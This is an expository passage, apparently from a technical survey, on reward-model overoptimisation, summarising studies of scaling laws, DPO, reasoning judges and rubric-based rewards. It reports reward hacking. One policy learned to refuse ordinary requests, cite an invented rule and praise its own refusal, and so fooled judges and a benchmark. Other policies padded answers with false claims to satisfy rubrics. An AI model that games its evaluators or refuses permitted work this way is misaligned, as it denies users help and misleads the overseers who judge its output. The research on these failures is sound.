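Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. A developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move at most $K$ nats from the reference policy. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain in true quality is at most

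$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Both limits come from the rule used earlier for the highest-scoring draft, that the best of $N$ independent normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. A policy that moves $K$ nats can be about as selective as picking the best of $e^K$ responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. About $2pM$ of them are relevant to the prompt, so the data can't support picking the best of more than that many. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a reward model that come within a constant factor of the limit.

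Suppose $p$ is 0.01 and there are 100,000 comparisons. Then $\log(1 + 2pM)$ is 7.6.

- With a KL budget of 2 nats, the gain is at most $2\sigma$, and more data wouldn't raise that limit.
- With a budget of 10 nats, the data are the constraint, and the gain is at most $3.9\sigma$.
- Doubling the comparisons to 200,000 raises the second limit only to $4.1\sigma$.
- Doubling the limit itself, to $7.8\sigma$, would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

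In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate the budget in nats.

For the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as proxies. The researchers increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then chose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any number of samples. These are the fits for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, where an $R^2$ of 1 would be perfect:

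| Peak gold score grows with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

This is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root. Ten data points are hardly enough to distinguish the first two rows, and when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With noiseless labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. All the tests selected or reweighted existing responses, so the law is still untested on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

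The formula describes a ceiling on the gain in true quality, not a decline. In the theoretical construction, the reward model gives each response its expected quality given all the comparisons. Raising this score raises true quality by the same amount on average, so the gain levels off without reversing once the information in the comparisons is used up. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured also requires a reward model that is overconfident about responses on which it has little data. Better use of the same data could in principle prevent a decline, but only more or better data can raise the ceiling.

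### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model, takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and turns it round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so training can adjust the policy directly until the chosen responses have the higher implied rewards.

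In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

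Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

No reward model gives a high score to an unfamiliar response here. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the policy instead goes wrong because the comparisons leave too much undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, where one judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The trained policy could therefore minimise the loss by giving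 A and B 50% each, or by giving them 1% each and C the other 98%. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

Overoptimisation can therefore happen without a separate reward model. The result doesn't rule out scalar scores as a cause, though, because DPO still fits one implied score to each response, using the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

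### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it agrees with people on comparisons held back from training, but this accuracy is a weak guide to how good the resulting policy will be. In experiments with synthetic preferences, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship for DPO and its variants when they compared models of the same size.

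One reason is that held-out comparisons contain few of the responses that optimisation will lead the policy to, as with the strange 1% above. Another reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. Suppose a policy writes three responses with equal probability, and a reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Each score is within 0.01 of the average, so the advantages are tiny and the policy hardly changes.

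Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. The time that training needs to improve the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The researchers also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly. This happens if the inaccurate model gives a single good response a much higher score than everything else.

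The researchers treated ArmoRM's scores as the truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained their reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten would raise its variance a hundredfold, so they first put all the models on a common scale.

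| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed model improved true quality, as measured by ArmoRM's score, much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training with one of the learned proxies even raised ArmoRM's score more than training with ArmoRM itself. Across all the reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is partly due to the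 experiment's design, which deliberately included a perfect ranking with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned proxies, true quality levelled off sooner and could then decline, and the more accurate reward models usually reached a given quality with less KL divergence. High variance alone was not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise as much. Which reward model worked best also depended on the policy, since scores that clearly separate one policy's responses may barely separate another's. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't reflect this dependence.

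A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, where the gaps between scores don't matter. Consistent with this, scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark based on accuracy, strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

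*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures of reward model accuracy that account for how much harm a mistake would do in training. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad, although some mistakes do no harm and a few even help. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the revised measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

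## Whether a richer judgement prevents overoptimisation

If reward models fail because they reduce a complicated judgement to one number, a judge that gives reasons or marks separate criteria should fail less. Wang and colleagues call the underlying argument the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It has three steps:

1. What people want from a response depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety.
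2. A reward model compresses these features into one score, so very different responses can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one might both score 1.
3. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring responses are easiest to produce, and fabricating a proof is easier than finding one.

They add that when developers retrain the reward model alongside the policy, the two can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

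This is a survey's hypothesis for organising other people's results, not a measured law. It is also very broad, covering even program checks that return only pass or fail, and the survey lists limited model capacity among the causes of compression. On that reading, almost any mistake by a reward model counts as compression, and a richer output format wouldn't necessarily reduce compression.

### When equal scores do harm

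Even a perfect score produces ties, because two answers can be equally good in different ways. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that compressing a judgement into one score doesn't by itself prove that hacking must occur, because one score can represent the whole ordering that a task needs. The paper is theoretical and reports no new model experiments.

A tie also doesn't move the policy by itself, since tied responses keep their relative odds at the optimum under a KL penalty. What happens depends on which of the tied responses the reference policy already writes more often, and on how the other responses score. Suppose a prompt asks for a difficult proof:

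| Response | True quality | Score | Share before training | Share after heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 1 | 1 | 1% | 4.8% |
| Fabricated proof | −1 | 1 | 20% | 95.2% |
| Admission that it found no proof | 0 | 0 | 79% | 0% |

The average score rises from 0.21 to 1, while average quality falls from −0.19 to −0.90. But if the reference policy had written valid proofs 20% of the time and fabricated ones 1% of the time, optimising for the same scores would have raised average quality from 0.19 to 0.90.

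Differentiating the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ gives a general rule. With $R$ for true quality and $r$ for the score,

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi^*}(R, r).$$

As developers relax the penalty, average quality falls whenever higher scores go with lower quality among the responses the policy currently writes. In the example, the covariance between score and quality starts at −0.15, so average quality falls at first, but with the two shares swapped it starts at +0.15 and average quality rises at first.

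If the score never ranks a worse response above a better one, this covariance can't be negative, however many ties there are. A coarse score can therefore miss a chance to improve the policy, but it can't make the optimal policy worse on that prompt. The damage in the example comes from scoring the fabricated proof above the honest admission.

So the second step of the hypothesis needs to be stronger: the score has to rank some worse responses above better ones, and the policy has to be able to produce them. Wahi separates two sources of such errors: requirements that the evaluator leaves out and requirements that it checks but misjudges. Adding criteria can fix omissions, but the evaluator can still misjudge every criterion on a longer list.

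Wahi also describes a case of misjudgement that did not involve training a model's weights. An automatic search rewrote the prompt of a defect-finding system. The new prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### How rarely a score is unhackable

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that lowers the expected true reward, following a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues. A score is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average score while lowering average quality, and very few scores meet this standard.

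To see why, take one prompt with a finite list of responses. Let $R_0$ be the list of the responses' true qualities, each minus their unweighted average, and define $r_0$ the same way from the scores. A change of policy adds some amount $\delta(y)$ to the probability of each response $y$, and these amounts sum to zero. The change raises the policy's average quality by $\delta \cdot R_0$ and its average score by $\delta \cdot r_0$, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

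Now choose a small multiple of

$$\delta = \frac{r_0}{|r_0|} - \frac{R_0}{|R_0|},$$

where $|r_0|$ is the length of $r_0$ as a vector. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, the average score changes in proportion to $|r_0|(1 - \cos\theta)$ and average quality in proportion to $-|R_0|(1 - \cos\theta)$. Unless the angle is zero, the score rises and quality falls. An unhackable score must therefore equal the true quality multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

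The argument needs these conditions:

- The policy can move a little in every direction. Language models roughly satisfy this, because they give every possible response some probability.
- Neither the score nor the quality is the same for every response.
- Developers compare policies by their averages.

If developers are only choosing among five saved versions of a policy, many more scores are safe, because a score only has to avoid reversing the order of any two versions.

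Even a score that ranks every response correctly can be hackable in this sense. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 0, 1 and 10, and scores of 0, 9 and 10. A policy that writes the worst response half the time and the best response the other half averages 5 on both measures. If it switches to writing the middle response every time, its average score rises to 9 while its average quality falls to 1.

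Optimisation would not normally make that switch, because always writing the best response scores even higher, and by the covariance rule quality never falls along the path of optimal policies. Unhackability is therefore a much stricter standard than avoiding overoptimisation. It also gives richer judgements no advantage, because any judgement that ends in one number per response has to meet the same condition, and a plain scalar reward model would meet it if its scores were accurate enough.

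### Overoptimisation when the truth is one number

In Gao's experiments, the ground truth was a gold reward model that gave each response a single score. A proxy with a single output could have matched it exactly, yet the gold score still fell under heavy optimisation against the proxy. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even when the proxy doesn't have to compress many dimensions into one output.

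That result doesn't clear the labels, though, because the comparisons left out how much better the winner was.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, kept that information. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model that reasons in text before giving a response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. It scored about 164,000 responses, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores directly. They trained three policies against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

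Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size, though larger judges delayed the decline and usually allowed a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the decline.

In this experiment the labels used the same scale as the truth, so neither a missing dimension nor a missing strength of preference can explain the decline. The remaining explanation is that the small judges were trained on a limited set of responses written by other models, and the policies came to produce responses unlike those. Richer information may still help in practice, where human aims have many dimensions, but it can't be enough by itself if the judge scores unfamiliar responses wrongly.

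### Feedback as a rewritten answer

A reward model can give a richer output than a single score by writing text. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the reward model takes either response from a training pair and learns to write the chosen one, so it corrects rejected responses and copies chosen ones. This uses ordinary comparisons and needs no extra labels.

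The policy can't train on a rewritten answer directly, so the researchers turn it into numbers:

1. Every token before the first difference between the response and the rewritten version gets +1.
2. From that point on, the reward model reads the response one token at a time and predicts the next token.
3. A token that differs from the prediction gets −1, and a token that matches gets 0.

Suppose each word is a token, and the policy writes "The museum opens at nine on Sundays" where the reward model would write "ten" instead of "nine". The first four words get +1 each, "nine" gets −1, and the last two get 0 if the reward model would have continued in the same way. The rewards add up to 3.

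To test whether the separate token rewards mattered, the researchers also ran PPO with only their sum. That version has the same reward model and the same training data, but gives the policy one number per response. These are the results for dialogue summaries, where 61% of the preferred summaries in the training data were the longer of the pair. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

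| Reward | Length, 2B policy | Win rate, 2B policy | Length, 7B policy | Win rate, 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 147 | 50% | 147 | 50% |
| Ordinary scalar reward model | 162 | 61% | 164 | 54% |
| Rewriting model, one summed number | 145 | 80% | 144 | 78% |
| Rewriting model, token rewards | 149 | 83% | 145 | 81% |

Nearly all the improvement remained when the researchers reduced the feedback to one number. The benefit here came from training the reward model to write a better answer, which forces it to learn more about good answers than just which of two is better.

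Safety training gave a different result. Policies trained to avoid harmful answers can learn to refuse too much, so the researchers measured helpfulness with a separate reward model. The 2-billion-parameter policy scored −3.45 before reinforcement learning and −9.57 after training with the ordinary reward model. Training with the summed reward barely improved this, to −9.16, but training with token rewards gave −4.14. The summed reward recovered part of the loss for the 7-billion-parameter policy, which scored −12.23 with the ordinary reward model, −8.22 with the summed reward and −4.03 with token rewards.

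This is the clearest evidence for keeping feedback separate until the update, because the last two conditions differed only in the format of the reward. But it supports locating errors within a response rather than scoring several qualities. Models judged all the responses. The tables compare finished policies, so they don't show whether quality would have declined with more training.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

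A generative reward model is a language model that gives its verdict in text. It may write only the verdict, such as "A" or "7", or reason first. The reasoning can cover many qualities, but very little of it reaches the policy, which receives only a number for each response. When one of Liu's judges scores a single response, the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. When a judge compares two responses, the reward for each response is its share of wins against the others in its group.

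Turning the judgement into a number may not be the weak point. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model writes a critique of several responses, and an ordinary scalar output layer then reads the critique and scores them. The researchers measured how well each design reproduced known rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, apart from ties:

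| Design | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Scores written as text after reasoning | 0.588 |
| Scalar output, no reasoning | 0.673 |
| Scalar output after reasoning | 0.712 |

Reasoning helped when a scalar layer turned it into a score. Scores written as text did worse than a scalar model with no reasoning, perhaps because a number with one decimal place is too coarse to express small differences. But the plain scalar model did best on the safety data, with 0.929 against 0.850 for the design that combined reasoning with a scalar layer. These figures come from test data similar to the training data, where reward models tend to perform best.

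### Better judges, worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether reasoning judges also train better policies for creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the measure of which was better. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 22,000 pairs and trained smaller judges on them.

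Some of the small judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges matched the gold judge's verdicts more often at every size. Each judge then supervised a policy through online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and DPO trains the policy on that choice. The judge's reasoning therefore affects the policy only through which story the judge picks.

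The researchers compared stories from different stages of training and used the gold judge's verdicts to calculate Elo ratings. The table shows how far the best policy trained by an answer-only judge was ahead of the best policy trained by a reasoning judge:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
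| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, by an average of 126 points across all eight. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about two in three comparisons. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their peak rating by the end of training, 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

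A related test compared versions of one reasoning judge saved at different stages of its training. The version saved after 300 steps agreed with the gold judge more often than the version saved after 250 steps (82.3% versus 79.2%), but the policy trained with it was weaker.

The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was harmful, because the answer-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. Only five of the eight intervals lie wholly above zero, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

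The gold judge is a bigger concern, because it was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the small judges and may have shared the answer-only judges' preferences. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, close to an even split. High ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

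### When the gold judge can be fooled

Liu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained a second group of judges to reason before scoring, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. Policies trained against these judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge, and the scores rose sharply after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then read the responses and found that the Llama policy they examined had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and praise its own refusal. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected did this. The gold judge gave such responses high scores, and rewriting its instructions to warn against the trick did not stop it.

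The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Although a reader would have found most of its answers useless, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

Reasoning alone wasn't enough to produce this apparent success. The table shows how well several judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed data (100 would be perfect agreement), and what happened to the policies they trained:

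| Judge | Agreement | Policy's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Overoptimised |
| No reasoning, given rubrics by the gold judge, 14B | 89.7 | Overoptimised |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 8B | 86.0 | Overoptimised |
| Reasoning, imitated the gold judge, 4B | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, imitated the gold judge, 8B | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning agreed with it less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason. But the smaller judge probably shared more of the gold judge's mistakes, so a trick that fooled one would also fool the other.

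This may also explain why the two studies appear to disagree. Raychev's reasoning judges, trained by reinforcement learning alone, failed, and so did the judges Liu trained that way. In both experiments, the judges that did best resembled the gold judge, which gave answers without reasoning in one study and reasoned in the other. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

Longer reasoning helped, as measured by the gold judge. Judges that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to more severe overoptimisation than those that averaged 200, and judges that averaged 982 did better than both. Running the reasoning judges took as many computers as training the policy, and comparing responses in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them one at a time.

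A gold score that falls while the proxy score rises shows that the proxy has failed. A rising gold score is weaker evidence of success, because the policy may have found a weakness that the gold judge and the proxy share.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks quality down into written criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use an approach that Gunjal and colleagues and others had developed in 2025. Each prompt comes with its own list of criteria and weights. A language model, called the verifier, decides whether the response meets each criterion. Positive weights mark things the response should contain, and negative weights mark faults. The reward is

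$$\frac{\text{weights of desired criteria met} + \text{sizes of the weights of faults avoided}}{\text{sizes of all the weights}}.$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right treatment, 3 for explaining the dose and 2 for not inventing a statistic. An answer that names the right treatment but leaves out the dose and invents a statistic scores $5/10 = 0.5$. An answer that names the wrong treatment but explains the dose and invents nothing also scores $(3+2)/10 = 0.5$. The policy gets the same reward for both, as the Proxy Compression Hypothesis describes, although developers can still inspect the verdict on each criterion.

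The researchers trained policies on medical and science questions with two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results but was not used in training.

They looked at the criteria that a policy had just started to satisfy, according to the verifier used in training, and calculated what share the whole panel rejected:

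| Verifier | Subject | Wrong credits on ordinary responses | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28% |

The third and fourth columns aren't directly comparable, because the third counts wrong credits as a share of all judgements, using the panel's majority vote. Still, the pattern is what one would expect when training selects for responses the verifier overrates. On the medical questions, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise as the main 7-billion-parameter policy.

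Both verifiers wrongly gave credit when a response met only part of a compound criterion, implied something it was supposed to state, or discussed the right topic without making the required claim. These made up 36%, 35% and 29% of one verifier's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini, the other verifier, made about seven times as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

Scores on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, confirmed that the policy trained with the weaker verifier had got worse. Its score peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

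The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and compare the probabilities the policy gives them with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The reward used in training kept rising, so developers could not have used it to decide when to stop.

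### What the rubrics left out

A more accurate verifier can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. The same three frontier models compared the original model with the policy trained on medical questions using the stronger verifier. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

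Their ratings on seven-point scales show what the policy had traded away:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that a response met by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria that required checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

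Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance is hard to avoid, because it is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could mislead. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't add more penalties and train again. They compared the panel with human graders only on individual criteria, and no people judged the responses overall, so the panel's preference for the original model could partly reflect a bias against long answers.

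The strong verifier still more than halved the fall in overall quality in both subjects, compared with the weak one. These policies needed both more accurate judging and a better list of criteria, because the two solve separate problems.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports this kind of decline. Under a fixed rubric, the score from a gold judge rises, peaks and declines while the training score keeps improving. The paper points out that a judge that was too generous by a constant amount would shift the gold curve but not bend it downwards, which agrees with the covariance rule above. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the tricks that work on rubric judges. It introduces a test environment that gives judges known biases, so researchers can see how each leads to hacking.

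### Where rubrics helped

At each step, *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of the rubric's criteria and scores all responses to the same prompt on the criteria that remain. The aim is to stop a policy from relying on a template that satisfies one fixed list. But dropping criteria can't add one that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair the faults in a rubric before reinforcement learning starts, and treats methods such as dropout as a complement.

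The Open Rubric System of Jia and colleagues writes new criteria for each comparison. The judge, a language model with no special training, describes how two responses differ. It then chooses weighted criteria based on those differences and rates the pair on each, from −2 to +2. If a response wins by 1 on accuracy (weight 3) and loses by 2 on tone (weight 1), its score is $(3 - 2)/4 = 0.25$. Program checks, such as whether the response kept to a word limit, add or subtract a fixed amount. Jia and colleagues call the result the "final scalar reward".

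During training, the system compares each response with one response picked at random from the same group. This saves compute, but because the criteria depend on the pair, the system may score two responses in a group on quite different criteria.

The researchers trained the same starting model on the same data with three different rewards:

| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Rubric, one response at a time | Rubric, pairs |
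|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The pairwise rubric did better on four of the five benchmarks, although JudgeMark-v2 accounts for most of the difference in the averages. This result is direct evidence that a richer judgement can train a better policy even when its final output is a single number.

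It's less clear how much of the gain came from the rubric. The judge had 235 billion parameters, and a judge that large might have given better rewards without any criteria. The researchers controlled for size on fixed comparisons, where a rubric judge built on Qwen3-8B averaged 82.6% across four benchmarks and a Skywork scalar reward model built on the same network averaged 77.6%. They did not report a matching comparison for policy training, where Raychev's and Liu's results show that the more accurate judge can produce the worse policy.
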